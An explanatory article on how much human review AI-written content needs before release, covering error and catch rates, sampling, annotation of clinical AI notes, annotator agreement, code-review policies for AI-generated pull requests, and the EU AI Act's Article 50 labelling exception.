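# Human review of AI-written content before release: how much checking is enough, and what software teams do

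## What it means to review AI output before release

Review before release means having people read a language model's output before customers or the public do. A language model is a program that produces text or code in response to instructions, and companies now use such programs to write news summaries, replies to customers, software and documentation. The output contains mistakes, often in fluent prose that looks no different from the correct passages around it, so someone has to decide who reads it first, how much of it, and how closely. Editors and software testers made the same decision long before language models existed, but a model can write more in an afternoon than a small team can read in a month.

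Suppose a software company is about to publish 2,000 help articles written by a language model. Each article explains one task, such as exporting an invoice or restoring a deleted file. Each article is an *output*, which is one piece of content that a language model produces, such as a summary, a chat reply or a code change. The *producing team* is the people who had the model write the articles and who decide when to publish them.

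Real help libraries reach this size. At Microsoft, five people used to review 1,900 self-service articles and 1,700 articles for support agents every six months, which was basically their full-time job, according to Microsoft's *AI for Knowledge Management*. At that pace, 2,000 articles would take them more than three months. The comparison is rough because they were checking whether existing articles were still accurate, and they relied on busy specialists to confirm it. Microsoft has since built a system that drafts articles with AI, and specialists still validate the drafts.

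### Errors, caught and missed

The team has to define an error before it can count errors. The checklist in GitLab's *Knowledge Article Review Process* (GitLab makes tools for software developers) covers formatting, accuracy, completeness and whether a customer can understand the article. A misplaced heading and a wrong instruction would both fail that check, but only the wrong instruction can make a customer delete the wrong file. For the 2,000 articles, a serious error means one that leaves a reader who follows the article unable to do the task, or worse off than before. It can be a false statement or an *omission*, where the article lacks something important. For example, an article might explain how to restore a file without mentioning that the restored copy overwrites the current one.

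Suppose that 60 of the 2,000 articles contain one serious error each. The *error rate*, the share of outputs that contain an error, is then 3%. Suppose also that a reviewer finds 60% of the errors in the articles they read. This share is the *catch rate*. An *escaped error* is one that passes review and reaches a user. Both rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, which also assumes that the reviewer fixes every error they find and never changes a passage that was already correct.

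Software testers have close equivalents for these terms. The catch rate corresponds to the "defect detection percentage" in the *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* from ISTQB, an international body that certifies testers. This is the number of defects that one stage of testing finds, divided by that number plus any found later. An escaped error resembles a "test escape", which O'Reilly's *Avoiding the Dreaded "Test Escape"* limits to bugs that users report and that testers could reasonably have found. For help articles, it is more useful to count every escaped error, because even a mistake that was hard to spot can cause a customer to lose a file.

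The testers' formula overstates the share of errors a reviewer caught when users don't report all the ones the reviewer missed, a weakness that matters for written content. If the reviewer finds 36 errors and users later report the other 24, the formula gives 36 out of 60, or 60%, which is correct. If users report only 6 of the 24, it gives 36 out of 42, or about 86%, though the reviewer did no better. A team that wants a more reliable figure can plant errors and count how many of them the reviewer finds, a technique that ISTQB (2021) lists as fault seeding.

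### Correcting the articles and measuring the batch

People review a batch of articles to correct the ones they read and to measure the quality of the whole batch, including the articles nobody has read. These two purposes are easy to confuse.

Suppose first that the reviewer reads all 2,000 articles. With a catch rate of 60%, they remove about 36 of the 60 serious errors and leave about 24, so the error rate falls from 3% to 1.2%. If a second reader went through all the articles and also caught 60% of the remaining errors, about 10 would be left. The second reader will probably catch a smaller share, because a careful reader has already missed these errors once.

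Now suppose the reviewer reads 100 articles, picked at random. About three of them contain a serious error, and the reviewer finds about two. About 58 errors remain in the batch, so the error rate falls only from 3% to 2.9%. ASTM, the standards organisation, calls the average share of defective items that remains after inspection the "average outgoing quality", and reviewing the sample barely improves it.

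The review was useful as a measurement. Before reading, the team had no idea whether the batch contained 6 bad articles or 600. With a catch rate of 60%, two errors found in 100 articles suggest a true rate of about 3.3%, or 67 bad articles in the batch. That is close to the actual 60, and it took a twentieth of the reading needed to check every article. The estimate also covers the 1,900 articles nobody opened, provided the 100 were chosen at random.

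The estimate is imprecise, though. Western Electric's *Inspection Procedures*, part of a quality-control handbook from the American telephone equipment maker, illustrates this with repeated samples of 100 parts from a supply with a known defect rate of 4%. Some samples contained more than four defective parts and some fewer. On the assumptions above, a reviewer of 100 random help articles would find no serious errors about one time in six, and four or more about one time in ten. A team that found none and took that result at face value would think all 2,000 articles were free of serious errors, while a team that found four in a sample from the same batch would estimate that it contained more than 130 bad articles.

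Both calculations also depend on the catch rate. A team that reads everything and finds 36 errors may well believe it has found them all, because nothing marks the 24 it missed. It can learn that they exist only by estimating the catch rate. Similarly, a team that checks a sample and assumes its reviewer catches every error would put the error rate too low, at 2%.

The two purposes call for reviewing different articles. To measure the batch's error rate, the team has to choose articles at random. To prevent harm with limited hours, it would do better to start with the articles that most people will open, or those where a mistake does the most damage. If 100 articles drew half of all visits, reading those 100 would still remove only about two errors, but many customers would otherwise have seen them. The team could not use the result to estimate errors in the remaining articles, because popular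 articles may describe the simplest tasks and the model may have made fewer mistakes in them.

Western Electric gave the two jobs to different people. "Sorting" meant going through the product to remove defective pieces. "Acceptance inspection" meant examining some of it to decide whether to pass it on. When a process could not yet produce good enough parts, the shop that made them was to sort them all, and a separate inspection department was to check only a sample. The reasoning was that a shop that has to do its own sorting will want to improve the process until sorting is unnecessary. According to the handbook, sampling was also usually more accurate than full inspection, because inspectors who check every piece get tired, and product that had passed a 100% inspection sometimes turned out to contain a surprising number of defects. Telephone parts are much more alike than help articles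 are, so the argument about incentives applies to a software team more easily than the factory's numbers do.

A sample can also support a decision without giving a precise estimate. Engineers developed acceptance sampling because they wanted a rule for shipping goods. An inspector checks a random sample and passes or rejects the whole batch based on the result. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the American standards institute NIST, gives the example of wartime bullets. If an army test-fired every bullet, it would have none left, but if it tested none, it might find out in battle that they don't work. Reading an article doesn't use it up, so a software team can always read them all, and it samples to save time and money.

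Measuring errors can also help the team correct them, in which case fewer than 58 would remain. Suppose both errors in the sample occurred because the model worked from an old manual and described a menu that no longer exists. This is a *failure mode*, a specific, recurring way of going wrong. The team can search all 2,000 articles for the menu's name, or replace the manual and have the model rewrite the affected articles. After finding two errors by reading, the team might then remove twenty. To do this, someone has to record what kind of error each one was, which is the purpose of annotation, or marking up outputs with judgements about them.

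The law now defines human review for some texts. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule probably doesn't cover an article about exporting invoices, but it might cover one with advice on health or consumer safety. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checks, automated reviews and quick approvals by editors who have not engaged with the content do not qualify. The exception lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off. Because these requirements apply to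 each text individually, on a natural reading a team that samples 100 of 2,000 articles has reviewed only those 100, however much it has learned about the rest.

### Fixed content and live answers

The help articles are fixed content, written before any customer sees them and identical for every customer. Many products also generate answers live, only when a user asks for them.

The language-learning company Duolingo has used models both to draft lesson material and to talk with learners live. In the lesson process Duolingo described, a model drafts practice sentences, and a teaching expert picks three and edits them where necessary before they enter the app. Duolingo's Video Call feature, on which Fortune (2024) reported, lets learners hold an unscripted conversation with an AI character called Lily. An expert can read every lesson sentence in advance, but not Lily's replies, because they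 do not exist until the conversation takes place.

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, by the Google researchers Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), starts from the problem that users can enter endlessly many prompts and the system can return endlessly many responses. The same prompt can produce different answers at different times, and a small change in wording, spelling or even spacing can alter an answer dramatically. The guide advises developers to assemble a test set that resembles what real users will ask, covers the variety of the subject, and changes as the product changes. A reviewer can then read the system's answers to those questions.

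In that case, the reviewer reads a sample of likely outputs, not the texts that users will receive. Reading the sample can show how a live system fails and roughly how often, but correcting it does not fix the answers users get. If two of 100 trial answers are wrong, the team has to change what produces them, such as the instructions to the model or the documents it draws on, and then test again. The error rate is also harder to estimate than it is for 2,000 finished articles, which a team can sample at random because it has the complete list. For a live system, the team has to guess what customers will ask next month, and its estimate is only as good as that guess.

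Some arrangements fall in between, as when a support agent lets a model draft each reply, then reads the draft and sends it. The text is new every time, but a person sees it before the customer does and can correct it. European rules normally require providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules, notes an exception for replies that a human, acting as the customer's main contact, has "properly" reviewed and sent. The labelling rule for published text does not apply to a news summary that a chatbot generates for a single user, because the European Commission does not regard the summary as published.

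One product often combines the two kinds of content. A chatbot on the company's help site may well draw on the 2,000 articles, and an error that reviewers missed in one of them can then appear in many live answers. Managers at Microsoft give this as a reason for keeping their articles accurate.

### Five answers to how much review is enough

Some people think the producing team should check every output in full before anyone else sees it. Others would have the team read outputs until it stops finding new failure modes, which researchers call saturation. A statistician would instead compute the sample size in advance from the precision or level of risk the team will accept. A more recent proposal is to have an LLM judge, a language model that grades model outputs, read everything while people check the judge. Some teams would release the content with a warning that it may contain mistakes,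 then learn from what happens when people use it.

These views differ on three questions. The first is how many errors human reviewers catch. At a catch rate of 90%, reviewers who read all 2,000 articles would miss 6 serious errors, and at 30% they would miss 42. The second is what software teams do in practice, since a rule protects few users if no team can follow it under a deadline. The third is when another hour of checking is worthwhile. That hour is easier to justify for the article about restoring deleted files than for the one about exporting invoices, because a mistake in the former can permanently lose a customer's work.

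## Annotating outputs line by line and classifying the errors

Annotators label all or part of an output with judgements such as "fail", "invented fact" or "serious". Most published studies follow the same order. The organisers choose a unit of text and put the source beside the output. Annotators then mark each unit, give every error a type and a severity, look for omissions in a separate reading, and settle their disagreements. Several of these steps can change the measured error rate severalfold for the same text.

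The most detailed examples come from medicine, where clinics use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Help articles are very different from doctors' notes, but they can be reviewed with almost the same procedure.

### The unit and the source

The unit is the piece of text that receives one judgement. If the unit is the whole help article, the annotator reads it and records a pass or a fail. This is quick, and it matches the team's decision about whether to publish the article. But a "fail" doesn't show the person fixing the article where to look. Marking each sentence does, and it also makes it harder for the annotator to skim. A sentence can still be half right, as in "Deleted files stay in the trash for 60 days, and only administrators can empty it." Splitting the text into single claims solves that problem, but the splitting takes some extra work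 and leaves more items to judge.

The annotator also needs something to check the text against. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used software that showed doctors each sentence of an AI-written note and highlighted the closest matches in the transcript of the consultation. For help articles, the annotator needs the manual the model worked from and also the product itself open on the screen, because the manual may be out of date, as it was in the case of the missing menu. Researchers mostly use the word *hallucination* for text that the source does not support, so a sentence based on an outdated manual can be false without being a hallucination.

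### Types, severities and omissions

Here is how an annotator might mark up a short and unusually bad article about restoring a deleted file.

| Sentence in the article | What the product does | Type | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the Tools menu and choose Trash. | The Tools menu no longer exists. | Wrong fact | Serious |
| Select the file and click Restore. | The same | None | None |
| You have 60 days to restore a file. | It keeps files for 30 days. | Wrong fact | Serious |
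| The file's owner will receive an email. | It sends no email. | Invention | Minor |
| (No sentence) | The restored copy overwrites the current one. | Omission | Serious |

Error types should help someone fix the problem. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, classified an error as an inaccuracy if the correct information was in the original note and as a hallucination if it wasn't. A team might address inaccuracies, where the model garbled information it was given, by changing the model or the prompt. It might address hallucinations, where the model filled a gap, by supplying the missing document.

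A good list of error types is hard to write before reading any outputs. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tried out a tool that summarises patient records and wrote free-form comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers then sorted the comments into 11 categories. The physicians also marked each summary positive or negative, and some of those marked positive came with criticisms that the mark alone would have hidden.

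Severity depends on what the error could cause, so it needs its own column. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes a similar test for an AI reviewer of clinical notes, based on whether a clinician would have a meaningfully different understanding of the patient. For the help articles, the test is still whether the error leaves the reader stuck or worse off.

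An annotator can't find omissions, the last row of the table, by reading the article alone. They have to go through the source and ask of each fact whether the article contains it and, if not, whether it should. The second question calls for judgement, because any summary leaves things out on purpose. When the source is a product, the list of facts is practically endless, so it would be sensible to write down what an article of this kind must mention, such as time limits and anything the reader can't undo, before opening the article. The San Diego physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations only 5 times, even though, as Kahl and colleagues point out, missing information is harder to detect.

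### A low rate per sentence and a high rate per document

Asgari and colleagues applied this procedure to AI-written clinical notes, on what they believe is the largest scale yet. All of them worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes a tool for writing such notes, and they wanted to find out which prompts and workflows produced the safest ones. They tested 18 configurations, nearly all using GPT-4, on 25 consultations each, which produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. They recruited 50 doctors, who had to pass a quiz on the method and received £5 per note. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. When they disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

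The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and 84 of those (44%) were major. Of the 191, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, where the note denied something clinically relevant, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 asserted a cause that nobody had stated. The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major.

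There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the two headline percentages make omissions look only about twice as common because they have different denominators. The notes also had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, even though, as the paper stresses, a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was. A reviewer who only checks whether each sentence is true would miss all the omissions.

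I would not read 1.47% as the error rate of any particular product.

It averages over good and bad configurations. One configuration, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total. Another consisted of notes written by clinicians, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes and fewer omissions. The GPT-4 version also dates from 2023. The annotations were most useful for comparing prompts. Between two versions of a structured prompt, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1, though with 25 notes per version, the second change could easily be due to chance.

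The share of notes containing a hallucination is probably much higher than 1.47%, because the average note had about 29 sentences. If each sentence has an independent probability *p* of containing a hallucination, a note of *n* sentences contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 29, that is 35%. Errors probably cluster in certain notes, which would lower the figure. The maximum is 42%, which would require each of the 191 hallucinated sentences to be in a different one of the 450 notes.

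Williams and colleagues used the document as the unit. Two emergency-medicine residents checked each of 100 summaries that GPT-4 had written from real emergency notes. They found a hallucination in 42% and an omission in 47%, and only 33% had no errors. The 42% is almost thirty times the 1.47% rate, but much of that gap could come from the unit alone. The definitions differed too. The most common kind of hallucination, with 15 cases, was the model filling in details that someone had redacted to protect the patient. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, which are hard to compare without knowing the unit used for each.

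If each help article has 30 sentences, the 60 serious errors are spread across 60,000 sentences. The team could truthfully say that 99.9% of its sentences contain no serious error, even though 3% of its articles contain one.

### Pass or fail, grades and weighted scores

Once the annotator has marked the errors, the team may want a single verdict on each article. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers to test AI products, recommends grading each article pass or fail rather than on a scale from 1 to 5. They argue that annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. A scale also requires a larger sample to detect a change in the average grade. For teams that want more detail, they suggest several pass/fail checks.

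Husain and Shankar's guide suggests reporting one pass rate for the checks that should block a release and another for problems the team can tolerate, so that a misplaced heading doesn't count the same as a lost file. In the table above, any "serious" error would fail the article, and the "minor" one would go on a list for later.

Translation researchers took a different route. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, expert annotators highlight the exact words that are wrong and give each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula turns the marks into a score. In the common version that Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, describe, each major error costs five points and each minor error costs one:

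score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

The article about restoring files, with three serious errors and one minor one, would score −16. An article twice as long with errors at the same rate would score −32, although it is no worse per line. Kocmi and colleagues raise this problem, and dividing the score by the number of words would fix it. The weights are a bigger worry for a release decision, because five clumsy phrases lower the score as much as one instruction that destroys a customer's file. Researchers mostly use the scores to rank translation systems, and the weights may be acceptable for that, but a team deciding whether to publish an article would do better to look at the serious errors directly.

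MQM is also expensive. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that annotating a passage this way costs up to about ten times as much as only scoring it, partly because trained experts can charge twice as much as other bilingual annotators. Their cheaper method drops the error categories. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, with a special tag for missing content, and then score the passage from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. In a test on English-to-German translations, this method and a fresh round of MQM each ranked pairs of systems the same way as an earlier expert annotation 94.9% of the time. A team that only wants to know which of two models writes better articles could save money with the cheaper method. But without the error types, it would lose the clue that several errors came from the same old manual.

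### A quick review before wider release

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a test of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, before the university deployed it widely. The 31 physicians who volunteered used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 (4.7%). Each physician rated drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards. They recorded on a form whether the draft wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation, left something out, made something up, or showed bias. They also rated each error's severity from 0 to 5, based on the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

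Omissions were again the most common problem, in 18% of the notes. Hallucinations appeared in 11.5%, wrongly included information in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. In 19 notes (5.3%), the physician gave at least one error a severity of 4 or 5. One such error was a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had an error that serious.

Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time to read the note. But only one physician judged each draft, from memory and without a transcript, so nobody could measure agreement, and an omission that the physician had also forgotten would not show up. The sample wasn't random either. The organisers asked for 10 ratings on each of two days, and most physicians did fewer. The pilot seems well worth its modest effort as a way to learn what kinds of error to expect before a wider launch,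 but its percentages are less dependable.

The pilot also shows how an overall score can hide a dangerous error. Each note started with four points, one for each type of error, and lost 0.2 points per level of severity. A note with a single error, of the highest severity, therefore scored 3 out of 4. Only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least 8 of the 19 notes with a serious error scored 3 or more.

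Husain and Shankar give a comparable pace for a first look at an application's outputs: 20 to 50 in half an hour, or 36 to 90 seconds each. Checking every sentence against a source in both directions must take far longer, but Asgari and colleagues give only the price per note.

### How strict the annotators are

Even with a fixed unit and a list of error types, someone has to decide how wrong a sentence must be before it counts. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, measured how much this threshold matters. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes, and used AI models as the annotators.

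One model checked every note twelve times, looking for a different kind of error in each of the first eleven passes and for anything else in the last. It found 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough for further review. For each of these, two models from different companies read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject the possible error if there was any defensible reason to. A third model decided when they disagreed. After this review, 618 errors remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

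A physician on the research team and an outside clinician checked samples of the result without knowing which items the models had accepted. The physician upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and the outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected items they saw to be genuine errors. Either the models were much stricter than the clinicians, or people asked to confirm an error tend to say yes. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't show which explanation is right.

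They then reviewed 115 of the notes again and changed only the instruction, telling one of the models to keep any suspected error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. With a different model and the original strict instruction, the share was 55%. Strictness also changed the mix of errors. The strict reviewers accepted 32% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements, which they could look up, but only 6% of the suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, 10 were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Other researchers would count a fact in the wrong section as missing.

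Human annotators vary in the same way. When Kocmi and colleagues had experienced annotators repeat an earlier MQM exercise on the same translations, the new group marked 0.53 errors per passage, compared with 3.37 for the original group. Kocmi and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the annotators themselves. If a team tightens its standard halfway through the 2,000 articles, its measured error rate could jump even though the model's writing hasn't changed. To compare two batches, the team needs to use the same written standard for both, and preferably the same annotators.

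### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people independently annotate the same 200 sentences. Each marks 10 as wrong, and 6 sentences appear on both lists. Each person therefore marked 4 that the other passed, and both passed the remaining 186. They agree on 6 + 186 = 192 sentences, or 96%.

That sounds excellent, but an annotator who marked nothing at all would agree with either of them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the actual agreement with the agreement to expect from two people who each mark 5% of the sentences at random. The chance that both mark a given sentence is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that both pass it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so they would agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa is the actual improvement on chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

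κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fox and colleagues describe 0.44 as moderate, and Kahl and colleagues describe their own 0.64 as substantial.

Raw agreement can therefore be high when kappa is mediocre, and the reverse also happens. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a human evaluation of whether unsupported diagnoses had spread from AI-written notes into later summaries found agreement on 22 of 24 pairs. That percentage is lower than in the example above, but the kappa is much higher, which implies that "yes" and "no" were about equally common. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of clinicians judged whether 117 planted errors were meaningful. They agreed on 69.2% and answered "yes" 80.3% of the time. The paper reports only raw agreement, on the grounds that it is more stable for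 these data. A version of kappa for changing pairs of raters, calculated from those two percentages, is about 0.03.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, 200 sentences (invented example) | 96% | 0.58 |
| *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* | 91.7% | 0.83 |
| The two AI reviewers in Fox and colleagues | 86.2% | 0.44 |
| *When Rubrics Fail* | 69.2% | about 0.03 (calculated here) |

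When errors are rare, kappa is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the two annotators had flagged 7 of the same sentences instead of 6, kappa would have been 0.68, and with 5 it would have been 0.47. A team should keep the underlying counts, because one sentence can change kappa by about 0.1.

Even careful annotators can have low agreement, because experts can differ about what counts as a mistake. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians judging whether an error was present reached a kappa of only 0.26 with one another. How a team settles such differences affects its error rate. In the example, 6 sentences count as wrong if both annotators must flag them, and 14 if one is enough, so the rate is either 3% or 7%.

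Husain and Shankar suggest that annotators label the same examples separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on. For each, they should identify which part of the instructions caused the disagreement and add a rule or an example that would settle it next time. They then relabel the affected items, and if they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records why. Williams and colleagues used a similar process, with a senior physician deciding the cases the two residents could not resolve.

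### One annotator or several

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give the final say to a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". One person who knows the product and its users applies one standard and has no disagreements between reviewers to resolve. That is enough when the aim is to find and fix problems. If the expert notices that an article describes a menu the product doesn't have, a second opinion adds little.

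A second annotator is more useful when other people will rely on the error rate, because nobody can tell from one person's marks whether a colleague would have counted twice as many errors. Husain and Shankar also allow for several annotators in larger organisations that work across different fields or cultures. A second reader also finds errors the first one missed. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, found that professional translators reviewing a colleague's annotations added errors equal to more than half the original number.

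A second annotator who can see the first one's marks may accept some that are wrong. When Riley and colleagues planted false error marks among the existing annotations, the translators left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one translator kept 79%. Building on a colleague's marks is a reasonable way to find more errors, but a team that wants to measure agreement needs two people who each start from an unmarked copy.

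Paying two people to annotate every item doubles the bill. For the help articles, it would be cheaper for two people to annotate a shared set, settle their differences and leave the rest to one of them. At an error rate of 3%, a random set of 50 articles would contain only one or two serious errors, too few for this to work well. The team should add articles it already suspects are wrong, and leave those out when estimating the batch's error rate.

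## The view that the producing team should check everything before anyone else sees it

Annotating all 2,000 help articles would take months. On one view, the producing team has to do this work, and should finish before a colleague, an editor or a customer opens a single article. Programmers argue for this most forcefully. They already had a custom of reviewing each other's work through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared program that someone else reviews before merging. With a language model, anyone can now fill a pull request with thousands of lines that nobody has looked at.

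### Willison's rule for programmers

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, describes junior engineers who send their coworkers huge, untested pull requests and expect the reviewers to sort them out. He considers this rude and a waste of other people's time. He argues that programmers must prove their code works before they ask anyone to review it, and that this proof has two required parts.

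The first part is a manual test. The programmer puts the software into a known starting state, uses the new feature and checks that it works correctly. Willison likes to paste the commands he typed and their results into the pull request, and suggests a screen recording for changes that are harder to demonstrate. Once the ordinary case works, the programmer tries unusual ones. The second part is an automated test, a short program that anyone can run later to repeat the check. It should fail if someone removes the new code, since a test that passes either way doesn't show whether that code works. Willison warns against relying on the automated test alone because he has quickly regretted it almost every time.

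Willison, in *Anti-patterns*, put the rule more bluntly in March 2026: "Don't file pull requests with code you haven't reviewed yourself." He asks what value the sender of unread code is providing, since reviewers could have prompted a model themselves. He wants each change to be small enough to review efficiently. He also wants senders to read its description, because models write convincing ones, and to include some evidence that they checked the work.

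To test a help article manually, someone follows its instructions in the product. With the article about restoring a deleted file, the tester would notice the missing Tools menu within seconds. They would also find that the email never arrives if they looked in the owner's inbox, and they would notice the overwriting if the test folder happened to contain a current copy of the file. Somebody would have to look up the claim that customers have 60 days to restore a file, because the tester would only discover that error by waiting more than a month.

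### LLVM's policy

LLVM, an open-source project that makes compilers, which turn source code into working programs, has a similar rule for all contributors. The project saw more "nuisance contributions" written with the help of language models during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that accompanied the change. Contributors may use any tool they like, but they must read and review everything a model generated before asking another member to look at it. LLVM regards the contributor as the author and expects them to be able to answer questions about the work. The rule covers code, design proposals, bug reports and comments on other people's changes. In one of its examples of acceptable use, which is close to the help articles, a model drafts documentation and a contributor checks it for correctness and edits it before submitting it.

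LLVM justifies these rules by the work that contributions create for its maintainers, the people who review them and keep the project running. Under its "golden rule", LLVM should gain more from a change than it spends in maintainers' hours on the review. LLVM calls unreviewed model output an "extractive contribution" because it extracts work from the maintainers. They can ask for a justification and eventually have the discussion locked.

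The policy has one exception, for a bot that uses language models to help maintain some of the files that control how LLVM's software is built. The project will judge any future exception by whether it is useful or creates work for maintainers. This suggests that LLVM requires people to read everything mainly to protect its reviewers' time.

The developers of the database SQLite are stricter. In instructions from 2026 that Willison quotes, they refuse all code written by AI agents. They will look at a concise pull request as a proof of concept, but then they rewrite the change themselves.

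### The argument in five premises

Here is the argument laid out for any kind of output, including help articles:

1. A model can write an article in seconds, while a person needs much longer to check it.
2. If the producing team doesn't check the output, that work passes to whoever receives it.
3. The producing team knows what it wanted and which sources the model used, so it can check the output more easily than a stranger can.
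4. One check before release can replace many separate checks by the people who receive the output.
5. Only a person can answer for a mistake, and it should be a person who chose to release the output.

Therefore, the producing team should check everything before anyone else sees it.

Many programmers have complained that unchecked code shifts work onto reviewers. Simon Højberg, in an October 2025 essay that Willison quoted, wrote that reviewers had become "the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last". *Agentic Code Review*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), cites a developer who complained of being the first human to look at the code in a pull request. How much time reviewers lose, compared with what the sender saves, is a separate question. The claim needs adjusting for help articles, because most customers follow an article without checking it and can lose a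 file if it is wrong. The case for checking first is therefore stronger for help articles than for code, whose reviewers know how to find a bug.

The claim about knowledge is weaker. Osmani notes that when people wrote the code, they knew why they had written it that way, and a reviewer could check their reasoning. A coding agent's reasoning is usually lost once the code is finished. Someone who typed a one-line request and submitted the result may know little more about it than the reviewer does. Osmani would have the agent record what it was trying to do and which options it rejected, and would refuse to review a change without a stated purpose and proof that someone ran it.

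One check can replace many only if it finds most of the errors. At the 60% catch rate assumed earlier, a full reading would miss 24 of the 60 serious errors, so customers would still have reason to be careful.

The larger gap in the argument is that its premises cover who should check the output and when, but not how much of it the team has to read. Willison is right that "a computer can never be held accountable", but a manufacturer that inspects only a sample of its parts is still accountable for all of them. To show that the team should check everything, the argument would have to include a reason why someone must read each text.

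### Vouching for a text

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers such a reason. When people assert something, they stake some of their reputation on it and accept that others may ask what they meant or how they know. We rely on this because most of what other people tell us is hard to verify ourselves. If someone publishes a model's text as though a person had written it, readers will treat it as an assertion even though nobody has made those commitments. The essay adds that even if models turn out to have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posted it.

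On this view, a team that vouches for 100 articles has not vouched for the other 1,900. A customer who opens one of those to learn how to restore a file will assume that someone at the company knows how and has written it down. If nobody has read the article, that assumption is false, even if the article is accurate.

The essay also argues that if a model's text contains something surprising that you haven't investigated, you don't know enough to post it, and if you have investigated it, you could write something better yourself. It adds that there is no reason to post text that contains nothing surprising. This argument is stronger for forum posts than for help articles. Instructions for exporting an invoice should contain no surprises for the team that built the product, but they are still useful to a customer who has never done it. An employee who tested the steps might write a better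 article than the model did, but probably couldn't write 2,000 of them.

A team that samples could also defend itself with the essay's own account of assertion. According to the essay, part of asserting something is that your belief comes from a process that one would reasonably expect to produce true statements. A company that has measured its error rate at 3%, and corrects mistakes when customers report them, could claim to have such a process. I think this reply justifies the company in saying that its articles are usually right, but not in letting a customer believe that someone has checked the article on the screen.

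The essay also doesn't endorse review as a complete remedy. It points out that reading a text and leaving it unchanged doesn't make it any truer, and its objection weakens only as the person changes more of the text. But the objection is to text that people share as if someone had written it, so a company that clearly labelled its unread articles would avoid most of it.

### The exception in Article 50(4)

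European law gives publishers a similar choice between labelling a text and taking responsibility for it. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires a label on AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and an individual or organisation has editorial responsibility for publishing it.

This rule is in force as of December 2026. The European Commission's *Article 50* page shows the law as of 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments, and marks only paragraph 7 of the article, on codes of practice, as amended. The grace period that ran until 2 December covered only a different duty, the machine-readable marking of AI output by providers of older systems, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rule also applies to text that a model wrote before 2 August 2026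 if the organisation publishes it on or after that date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

Both conditions have to hold. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the person or organisation with editorial responsibility must hold the ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and that their identity and contact details should be easy to find. For example, an AI-written public safety warning qualifies for the exception if an official approves it before release and the relevant agency takes responsibility for it.

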